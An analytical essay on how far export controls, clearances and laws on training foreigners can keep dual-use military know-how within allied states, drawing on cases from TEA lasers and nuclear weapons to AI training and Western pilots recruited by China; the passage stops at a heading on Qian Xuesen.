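# The limits of access controls in keeping dual-use military know-how and capability within allied states

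## What access controls cover and how they are meant to work

An access control is any rule or barrier that determines who may receive, learn or use a technology. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, jet engines, encryption software and computer chips. The usual purpose is to share technology with allies while keeping it from rivals. Before 1940 the United States could not legally stop peacetime exports of militarily useful goods or information, and American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan nearly until the fighting began, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. In July 1940 Congress gave the president power over such exports for two years, and it kept extending that power. In 1949, with the Soviet Union now the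 likely adversary, Congress wrote the wartime procedures into a new statute.

The United States claims legal authority over American goods and technology even after they reach another country, and over foreign products that incorporate them.

### Four things a state may control

Physical objects, such as missiles, radars and chips, are the simplest things to control. A state may also control technical data. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data for weapons as the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify them, such as blueprints, photographs and instructions. The definition excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and anything already in the public domain.

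Skill is harder to control, because a person who has built guidance systems for ten years can help a foreign factory without handing over any drawings. States therefore try to control the help itself. Know-how consists of the data and skill needed to build, train or operate a system, as distinct from the system itself. Finally, a state may control use. A deployment right is permission to run or use a system for given purposes, and someone may hold it without possessing the system or being able to build one.

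In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Maletta (2018) classified transfers by what is transferred and how. Carrying a disc of controlled software in a suitcase is a physical transfer, while emailing the software or holding a workshop where an engineer explains controlled methods to a foreign audience is a non-physical one. From past cases, they concluded that data often has limited effect unless somebody also supplies knowledge and assistance, and that both often achieve little without controlled physical goods. They also found it hard to assess how much each contributes. These findings are a reasonable argument for controlling all of them at once, but they give little guidance on which control matters most.

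The law on use is the least settled. The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), described it as a response to a perceived gap in the government's power over foreigners who use controlled items through the internet or cloud services.

### Licences, clearances and shared lists

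The main access controls are two sets of American regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons, their components, related technical data and services that help foreigners with them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover dual-use items. Both rely on export licences, which are government permissions to send a given item to a given recipient. Arms exports need approval unless a specific exemption applies. Dual-use controls are more complicated because most dual-use trade is ordinary commerce. The 1987 dual-use list had 240 entries over 128 pages, from metal-working machinery to rubber, and the National Academies explained that the level of restriction depended on an item's military importance, its destination and sometimes its price.

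When a firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export, known as a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a firm can release technology through a conversation or by letting someone look at equipment that reveals how the technology works.

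Much therefore depends on nationality, which the two systems determine differently. For dual-use purposes, an Indian engineer who becomes a British citizen is treated as British even if she keeps her Indian citizenship, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The arms rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treat a release of technical data as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held, so the same engineer at a missile firm would count as both British and Indian. If she later becomes a permanent resident or citizen of the United States, the dual-use rule no longer applies to her, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*.

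According to older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (then called BXA), the EAR do not prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals, but they do regulate what the employer then shows them. The bureau's standard conditions for a deemed-export licence require the employer to explain the limits in writing, and the employee to certify in writing that she will not pass the technology on without any permission the rules require. After she returns home, the control depends mostly on that certification.

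Classified technology gets tighter treatment. A security clearance is an official finding that a named person may have access to secrets up to a given level. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, ranked the available protections in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually known as the Bucy Report. It put those for classified weapons systems first, because few people know the technology, the government knows who they are, and the department largely controls its movement. Export licensing came second and agreements with allies third. The ranking rests on the members' experience, not on a count of leaks. The top-ranked protection is also of limited use for dual-use technology, since no government can clear every employee and customer of a commercial industry.

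States agree on shared control lists because licensing achieves little if an ally sells the same thing without a licence. The Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), created in 1949, was an informal body not based on a treaty. By 1987 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and it kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods. Each member applied the lists through its own laws, which differed. The Defense Science Board complained that some members could control products but not data.

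Since 1996 governments have coordinated controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which depends on national law in the same way. In 2013 its members adopted controls on "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools. Bromley and Maletta reported that the US government delayed implementing them and pressed for different wording after strong protests from American technology companies and researchers.

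### One component, from licence to resale

Suppose an American firm makes a guidance unit, a sealed box of gyroscopes and electronics that keeps a missile on course, and the defence ministry of a NATO ally orders two hundred. The unit is unclassified, but it counts as "significant military equipment", a more sensitive class of arms, and is on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to limit the spread of missiles.

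The firm registers with the State Department and applies for a licence. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* (July 2026 text) requires the application to include the purchase documents and name the country where the units will finally be used. Before applying, the firm must determine who will use the units and for what purpose. Because of the units' class, the department will not issue the licence until it has a nontransfer and use certificate, in which the foreign recipient promises not to resell the units or send them out of the country without written American approval. If the contract is worth $100 million or more, Congress must also be notified, and approval must then wait at least 15 days except in an emergency.

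At delivery, the commercial invoice repeats the restriction, naming the end user and the country and stating that the buyer may not pass the units on, "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items". The sale is then subject to end-use monitoring, which checks that exported goods are with the approved user and serve the approved purpose. The State Department's monitoring programme, Blue Lantern, covers all exports made under ITAR. Under the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the department may refuse or revoke licences because of an unfavourable finding, and it may revoke them without prior notice.

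The ally's technicians now need to learn to test and install the units. Training them requires a separate approval because it is a "defense service", which under the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* includes training foreign persons, at home or abroad, in the operation, repair or use of a weapon. The manuals count as technical data. The definition of a defense service lacks the exclusion for textbook principles found in the definition of technical data, so on a plain reading an instructor would need permission to teach the repair of the unit even when using only published textbooks.

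Two years later some units fail. The ally may send them back to the American factory for repair without a new licence, as long as the work only restores their original performance. Returning upgraded units to the ally generally requires a new export licence. Alternatively, the ally's own technicians can repair the units using the help they have already received.

The ally then builds a missile around the guidance unit and finds a foreign buyer. The sale is subject to retransfer consent, the supplier's right to approve before a recipient passes the technology to anyone else. The guidance unit stays under ITAR as part of the new missile, and a change of use needs consent just as a change of owner does. An exemption lets the ally transfer American components inside its own weapons to other NATO governments, and to those of Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, if it notifies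 the State Department within 30 days. But the exemption excludes significant military equipment and items on the missile-regime list, so this sale needs written approval whoever the buyer is.

The nontransfer certificate relies partly on trust, since a government could break its promise. But American officials can ask where the two hundred boxes are, and an ally that sells them on puts its future supplies at risk. The State Department approved the course, but what the technicians later do with their skill depends on trust alone. If one of them moves to a firm that designs its own guidance units, he may still have a legal duty not to pass on what he learned, but officials have no box to count or invoice to read, and he may not know himself which part of his competence came from the Americans. Bromley and Maletta point out that such transfers can leave no clear physical trace, which makes them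 hard to prevent and hard to prove afterwards. Enforcement then relies on awareness and self-regulation among the companies and research institutes concerned.

### Lead time as the aim

The Bucy Report is named after J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive whose task force set up four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instrumentation and solid-state electronics. All four concluded that the purpose of controlling strategic technology is to preserve lead time, and that design and manufacturing know-how is most worth controlling. Know-how gives the buyer a base for further advances, not just the use of one product, and the supplier can never take it back.

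The subcommittees ranked seventeen ways that technology passes between organisations. Complete factories handed over in working order came at the top, followed closely by licences that include extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchange and training. Product sales without maintenance data, sales brochures and trade exhibits came near the bottom. The Defense Science Board therefore advised scrutinising teaching relationships closely and letting most product sales through quickly. It made exceptions for products of direct military significance and for "keystone" equipment, the one unusual machine that completes a production line. It also distrusted promises about end use and said they should not be relied on for transfers of know-how or manufacturing equipment.

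The Board called the ranking arbitrary. Its subcommittees were also full of executives from companies that found the licensing of product sales slow and frustrating, so the advice to relax it suited them. The argument about know-how does not depend on the ranking, but it implies that ordinary cooperation between allies is among the most effective ways of giving away what the report most wanted to protect. Co-development and co-production were the usual arrangements with Western partners, and the task force judged both "highly effective" at transferring key technologies. It largely passed over this problem because it considered allies only as possible sources of leaks to Communist countries.

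A lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. If one state can build the guidance unit in January 2030 and its rival can do so in July 2032, the lead is 30 months. Real estimates are much less precise. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the Western advantage over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

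Technological leads also shrink without any leak, because the leader has to find each improvement for itself, while the follower can draw on both its own work and what has become common knowledge. For incremental improvements, the Bucy Report therefore recommended only "a meaningful lead time" before release. It reserved outright denial for breakthroughs, where few people yet understand the new method and it has some chance of staying secret. Even then, it allowed release to certain CoCom members, but recommended giving no further strategic know-how to any ally that let such technology reach a Communist country.

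Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, also read the report as seeking a relative advantage in key areas rather than the complete prevention of progress elsewhere. That makes delay the fairer test of a control. Suppose the rival would have needed 18 months to build the guidance unit if the leader had sold freely, and needs 30 with controls in place. The controls have added 12 months, but they fail if the test is whether they prevented the rival from building the unit, as does nearly every control ever tried. The prevention test can also give controls credit for something they did not do, because a rival that never catches up may have been held back by its own factories and planners, which is how Levin and colleagues mainly explain the Soviet case. Measuring delay always involves a guess, however, because nobody can observe how long the rival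 would have taken without the controls.

The size of the lead also depends on how fast the leader advances. The National Academies held that the West's lead depended on continued Western progress, and that this required full exchange of technical information among Western countries. If a control delays the rival by six months but delays the leader by nine, because the leader's engineers can no longer work freely with allied colleagues, it shortens the lead by three months.

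## Know-how that cannot be written down

A rival that steals every drawing of a guidance unit may be unable to build one that works, because drawings leave out what the original engineers did by habit or without noticing. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea in Britain in the mid-20th century. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces it to Polanyi's fear of state control over science. On this account, governments could not run research for scientists if only working scientists could possess such knowledge.

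The more of the know-how is tacit, the less useful a leaked document is. A government that loses the blueprints can keep its lead for a while if most of the know-how is tacit, provided it keeps the people who have it. But a stolen file may be nearly as useful as a trained engineer when little of the know-how is tacit.

### Copying the TEA laser

Early in 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory got a new kind of gas laser to work. It pumped carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure with electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and became known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. Canada kept it classified until 1970, when it announced the laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

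In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique on. The case suited him partly because a laser either fires or does not, which made success easy to judge.

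Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one running, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved somebody going to work or study at the source laboratory. The helper also needed to have built the laser personally. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

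Rivalry explains some of this, because competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else. But often the people with the working laser did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. If the wire was too long, its inductance stopped the laser from working. A circuit diagram does not show the distance between parts, so a person with only the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench. A person who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

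Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, and a laboratory learning from it found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem alone.

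Collins acknowledged that he had picked a field likely to illustrate his thesis, and seven laboratories is a small sample. The successful builders had telephoned other builders, but anyone who can ask for help usually does, so the failed attempts from written sources are the better evidence. Even these failures do not show that contact was indispensable. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more sophisticated version, although the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them. One British laboratory, after failing to build its own laser, bought one from a Canadian manufacturer and so acquired the use of the technology without the know-how.

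The delay in this case lasted months, but it can be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire loses energy. Western scientists did not manage to repeat it until 1999, some 20 years later, and he attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

### Nuclear weapon design

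The most ambitious claim about tacit knowledge is that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this would happen, "in an important (though qualified) sense", if weapon design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to inventing than to copying.

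They began with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. Their text, as reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes how badly the physicists underestimated the work. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner warned a colleague not to join because the job would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

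Most of them worked on problems that the physicists had hardly considered. The original plan was to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, but plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, and the laboratory dropped that design in July 1944. It turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosive squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once. No previous use of explosives had required such precision. In 18 months of research the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many others as inferior.

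In the late 1980s, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers, who by then had computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers still considered a yield prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. A new recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and the country had around fifty good designers. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up.

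These interviews should be discounted somewhat because many designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing at the time, and it suited them to say that only testing could produce good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this problem, and answered that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A bigger difficulty is that the designers worked on small, light warheads in which a slight error could ruin the result, while a crude, heavy bomb tolerates larger errors.

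Other countries' attempts to copy the American bomb are more useful evidence. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium weapon in June 1945. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said the stolen information had not much reduced the number of experiments they had to do.

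More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war several of them compiled a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to copy the bomb. The returning scientists knew what the finished bomb should look like, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape and eventually changed the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and then spent several years learning to make the implosion system work.

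These durations are weak evidence that weapon design is hard to copy. The Soviet Union and Britain had to produce plutonium as well as design a weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Every foreign programme's first test also appears to have succeeded, which counts against the theory that copying is hard. The usual counterexample is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two tests, in 1953, failed even though it had access to the Los Alamos documents. But Livermore had chosen an untried material, uranium hydride, so its failures are better evidence of the risks of novelty than of the limits of documents.

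The Nth Country Experiment is also direct evidence that outsiders can design a bomb. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a design, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. They did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, which is where the British struggled. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that nobody could rule out a group with stolen bomb material making a crude weapon by taking short cuts.

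Dennis concluded more modestly, from much the same history, that a lack of tacit knowledge causes more early failures and makes a programme slower and more expensive, but probably does not stop it. The record supports this better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Later builders know that a bomb is possible, can buy computers and precision equipment that Los Alamos lacked, and can learn related skills in a civilian nuclear industry. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives the loss of tacit knowledge a smaller role, as one part of dismantling a system of materials, institutions and skills.

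### Germ weapons and fighter aircraft

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Much of the underlying biology was public, and some of the programmes she studied were well funded. But microbes behave unpredictably, and a procedure that works in one plant may fail in another. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures and experienced colleagues but still needed years to get production right. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had wealth and scientifically trained members, killed nobody when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, however, so the failure is limited evidence about the importance of skill.

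She also argued that covert programmes divide their staff into compartments to keep secrets, and that people who cannot talk to one another do not learn from one another's mistakes. The same applies to a state trying to protect its lead. A clearance system that keeps an explosives chemist from talking to a metallurgist protects what each of them knows, but may also prevent either from learning what the project needs.

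In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that copying weapons has become harder, despite global trade and computer espionage. Imperial Germany quickly produced battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, whereas China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite having far better access to foreign technology. They attributed the difference to the complexity of modern weapons. Designers of a modern fighter must make vastly more components work together than designers of an old battleship did, and a small change in one component affects many others. The experience needed to do this belongs to large organisations, which a spy cannot copy.

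The argument is persuasive about aircraft, but its two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity. The Chinese case also relies on outside estimates of how well secret aircraft perform.

### The gas centrifuge

The best case against this argument is the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. It spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift outward and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, can be drawn off. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant feeds the gas through many of them.

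Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. By his count, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and many or most of today's developing countries could arguably do the same. He found that lack of access to technology stopped holding countries back in the 1970s and 1980s. Pakistan's centrifuge programme drew on designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from Europe, but on Kemp's account a country could develop centrifuges without such designs.

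Kemp described an enrichment effort that was tiny compared with Los Alamos. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes him as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

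Supply-side controls try to stop proliferation by restricting technology. Kemp concluded that the controls in force when he wrote would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. If states can now make bomb material secretly and without outside help, Kemp argued, controls on technology will be inadequate, and governments may have to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. The slow spread of the bomb fits this argument fairly well, since many more countries could build one than have done so, and a lack of skill does not explain their restraint.

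Still, his count is not a success rate, because a secret programme that failed early may have left no trace, and a country outside the 14 may have succeeded with a bigger team or with foreign help. Iraq is a difficult case for him because by the 1991 Gulf War it had spent heavily for years and bought advanced equipment from Western companies, yet its uranium separation had not reached the scale it needed. MacKenzie and Spinardi cited a lack of skilled personnel, although Israel had also forced Iraq to rely on uranium by bombing its reactor in 1981.

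Kemp's finding weakens the case for controls even if their purpose is only to delay, because they can add little delay if a few dozen people can do the work with uncontrolled materials. The finding is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, because a centrifuge produces only the material for a bomb, and a state might find enrichment easy but implosion hard. That difficulty offers little reassurance to those trying to stop such a state, because the material was supposed to be the bottleneck.

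### Why some things are harder to copy

The availability of published science does not explain why some technologies are easier to copy than others. The physics of the atomic bomb was largely public by the 1950s, and there was already a considerable literature on the TEA laser when people were still failing to build one from it.

The number of parts explains more, because it seems to affect how many people are needed to supply the missing knowledge. A TEA laser has few parts, yet people who had only the papers failed to build one that worked, though one visit to the right laboratory could be enough to fix it. Twenty veterans of Los Alamos were not enough for a bomb, because the work had been divided among thousands of people.

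How much tacit knowledge a technology requires depends heavily on the tools available, which change over time. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and now a user needs only to learn the machine. Similarly, the first builders of cyclotrons, the early particle accelerators, often needed a student of the inventor, Ernest Lawrence, while an industrial firm today can buy an accelerator. Iraq's experience suggests a limit, since its staff still had to develop the skill to use the equipment it bought. But for any fixed technology, tacit knowledge probably gives less protection as tools improve. Kemp explained the centrifuge this way, arguing that countries had become more capable while the technology stayed the same.

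Learning by trial and error is also harder when each failure uses up material that is hard to replace. A team whose centrifuge breaks can build another, but a bomb designer cannot casually waste plutonium, so Los Alamos had to invent ways to study implosion without it.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Kemp and the Gillis arises because they define success differently. Kemp counts a country as successful if it builds a machine designed in the 1960s, while the Gillis count China as having fallen short if its fighter is worse than the best American one. Copying a fixed design gets easier every year, but matching the leader requires keeping up with its improvements. Tacit knowledge therefore helps an alliance much less if it wants to keep a crude weapon from ever spreading than if it wants its aircraft to remain the best for another decade.

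### Training large AI models

AI developers publish much of what a competitor needs. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and academics and companies have since published many training methods. The leading American companies disclosed less as their models became more valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and details of how its training data was constructed.

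Much of what companies withhold is nevertheless written down in files. It includes the code that spreads a model across thousands of chips and the data recipe, which specifies the training texts, their proportions and how they are cleaned. A thief could copy these files perfectly, which nobody could do with a machinist's skill. Using them would still take competent people and a great many chips, but a company that had both would be in a far better position than the Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's diagram.

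The remaining know-how is the experience of running very large training jobs. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model reports that the model's error rate suddenly jumped about twenty times during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved shortly before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. To test whether the skipped data was at fault, they fed it to the model at a different point, and it caused no jump. The remedy worked, but training was too expensive for them to establish a principled one. Like the laser builders, they could make something work without fully understanding it, but Google published the remedy for everybody to use. The same year, Meta released the logbook of its OPT model, which records crashes and at least 35 manual restarts over two months.

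Such knowledge does not stay tacit for long. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model without any irrecoverable jump in error or return to an earlier copy of the model. Engineers also learn a lot from small models, which cost little to retrain if a run fails, and use the results to predict how a large one will behave. In these respects training a model looks more like building a centrifuge than building a bomb. The largest training runs are the exception, because few people have ever run one and a failure wastes weeks of scarce computing time. If tacit knowledge protects a lead anywhere in AI, it is probably in these runs.

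Recent evidence suggests that AI laboratories can reproduce each other's methods quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not disclose the training method. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well by DeepSeek's own tests, and published its method along with a list of approaches that had failed. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the central effect in a small model that played an arithmetic game, using less than $30 of computing. Like the laser builders who failed, they worked from a paper, but they also had free software and a free model to start from.

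*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues from this that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up regulation.

None of this shows how much tacit knowledge mattered. Two models can score alike whether one laboratory reinvented the other's method, hired someone who knew it, or trained on the other's outputs. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning long before o1 appeared, in which case the four months between the two announcements do not measure how long copying takes. The Berkeley result was quick and cheap, but it reproduced an effect in a game, not one of the most capable models of its day. If a laboratory has a method that nobody else can reproduce, outsiders may not know it exists. To find out more, someone would have to do as Collins did and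 ask the engineers which attempts failed and whom they called.

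## Trained people who change employer or country

A rival that cannot learn a skill from documents can hire someone who has it. The transfer usually takes four steps, and different legal measures can apply at each.

A government or firm has the most control when it first trains someone. It can refuse a clearance, it may need a deemed-export licence if the trainee is foreign, and it can make secrecy a condition of the job. The secrecy duties continue after the person leaves. An American who receives a clearance promises for life not to disclose classified information, and trade-secret law bars a departing engineer from taking confidential files or using their contents. But people take their general skill and judgement with them, and courts usually let them use the ordinary skills of their trade in a new job, even if the old employer paid for the training. California, where most of the leading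 American AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

Offering a trained person work, or hearing such an offer, is rarely a crime, and even when it is, a recruiter abroad is hard to prosecute. The United States can put the recruiting company on its Entity List, which stops American businesses from exporting to it without approval, but the company can still advertise for staff.

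Some laws regulate the work itself once a trained person starts a job abroad. The American rule on defense services is the broadest, because prosecutors can charge someone for providing training without proving that any particular piece of information was passed on. They still have to learn that the training took place and get the trainer into custody.

### Western pilots and the Chinese air force

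In February 2026 federal agents in Indiana arrested Gerald Brown, a 65-year-old retired US Air Force major, and charged him with training Chinese military pilots. He has pleaded not guilty, and most of the details come from prosecutors.

Brown had served for more than two decades, including time in the reserves, and had flown and taught on several fighters. Hindustan Times' *The former Air Force pilot who was allegedly recruited* describes how he then lost a series of civilian jobs. The cargo airline UPS fired him in 2017 after a confrontation in the cockpit, and the aviation regulator revoked his pilot's licence a year later. He went on to teach in flight simulators for military contractors. One dismissed him in 2022 over allegations of sexual harassment. Lockheed Martin, where he taught on the F-35 stealth fighter simulator, dismissed him in November 2023 when it learned of this. The South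 Korean journalist 박 reported in *해킹보다 무서운 중국의 정보전…표적은 퇴역 조종사였다* that the next day he went to the Chinese consulate in Chicago for a visa.

By then, Brown had been discussing a job in China for months through a former Ecuadorian air force pilot who worked for a Chinese company called Stratos Aviation. Its owner, Su Bin, had pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal data from American defence contractors. The job paid about $18,000 a month, or roughly $250,000 a year with allowances. Brown may have been drawn less by the money than by the chance to fly a fighter again, a wish he dwelt on in his messages.

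The retired fighter pilot allegedly answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours on his first day in China, in December 2023. He then taught courses on electronic warfare and on suppressing air defences at a large air force training base in Shijiazhuang, according to *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say* (Rempfer, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that he met with Chinese military intelligence at least ten times and travelled to South Korea to collect documents from American airmen. His lawyers say that the prosecution "dramatically misconstrues" his work. In spring 2026 a court released him on a $200,000 bond to await trial under house arrest.

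Brown is charged with training a foreign military as a US person without the required State Department licence (US Department of Justice, *Former US F-35 Fighter Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services*, 2026). The experts whom CNN consulted disagreed about how much damage he did. Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, told Lendon (2026), in *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military*, that a simulator instructor might have taught only take-offs, landings and instrument flying, so "possibly no tactics". Carl Schuster, a former US intelligence official, thought that even the basics would be useful to China. A retired F-16 pilot told Rempfer that China already watches Western aircraft closely but can misread what it sees, and that an instructor can correct the mistakes, much as a visitor from a working laboratory did for the laser builders.

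Brown's is one of many such cases. In October 2022 the British defence ministry said that up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces, and press reports put the pay as high as £240,000 a year. Europe Sun's *Western traitors help boost PLA pilot training*, relying on the Daily Mail, gives a later count of at least 18. Six taught air combat, six taught submarine hunting and six instructed future test pilots. The two counts may overlap, and neither comes with a list that outsiders could check. In June 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that China was hiring former fighter pilots from several NATO countries and Australia through private companies in South Africa and China.

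The best known of these companies is the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, founded in 2003. Between 2013 and 2019 it allegedly ran a course for Chinese fighter weapons instructors at Chinese air bases, similar to the US Navy's "Topgun" school. The United States sanctioned the academy in 2023, and a senior Justice Department official has called it a pipeline for NATO aviation expertise. The academy says that it has obeyed the law in every country where it operates, that it never deliberately sought serving NATO personnel, and that it is one of many firms selling flight training to China. Its claim to have acted legally is a weak defence, because often no law prohibited such training. British intelligence agencies reportedly watched former pilots teach in China for years without being able to stop them, until Parliament passed the National Security Act in 2023.

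### The Duggan case and the Australian law

Daniel Duggan flew for the US Marines for 12 years, moved to Australia in 2002 and became an Australian citizen in January 2012, giving up his American citizenship, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Marine pilot accused of training Chinese aviators loses extradition appeal* (2026). American prosecutors allege that he trained Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012 while an instructor for the academy, and that he received about nine payments totalling 88,000 Australian dollars. The training allegedly included landing on aircraft carriers. He denies the charges.

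Australian police arrested Duggan in October 2022 at American request, and the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024. His lawyers argued that training foreign pilots had not been a crime in Australia at the time. A judge dismissed his challenge in April 2026, ruling that Australian law did not require the conduct to be an offence in both countries (Baird Maritime, *Former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military loses extradition appeal*). On 4 December 2026 officials drove him to Sydney airport to hand him over, but his lawyers obtained an emergency order that sent him back to prison. They now argue that the government missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him. The court barred his surrender until 11 December, when it was due to hear the matter (The Straits Times, *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted at Sydney*, 2026).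 Although Australia is one of Washington's closest allies, Duggan has spent longer in custody there awaiting extradition than the alleged training lasted.

Australia closed the gap in its own law in 2024 with the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act. Former defence staff now need the defence minister's permission to work for the military or government of most foreign countries. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train those militaries or governments in military tactics, techniques and procedures, or in the use of listed military technology. The minister must refuse if the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations, and has exempted close allies such as the United States and Britain. Anyone who does such work without permission faces up to 20 years in prison. The law resembles the American rule on defense services, but it goes further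 for former defence staff because it covers any work, not only help with weapons. Enforcement still depends on the government finding out, and a pilot who intends to stay in China can ignore the law.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much time these pilots saved China. A Chinese fighter first landed on China's first aircraft carrier in November 2012, soon after the training Duggan allegedly gave. But China had also bought a prototype carrier fighter from Ukraine and practised on a mock deck ashore. Duggan's aircraft, the Harrier, lands vertically, while Chinese carrier fighters land by catching a wire, so it is hard to say what he could have added. Such cases also harm the alliance, even if China does not learn to fly better. Layton said that if he were an ally flying the F-35, he would ask the Americans what Brown had passed on and which tactics to change.

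### Qian Xuesen

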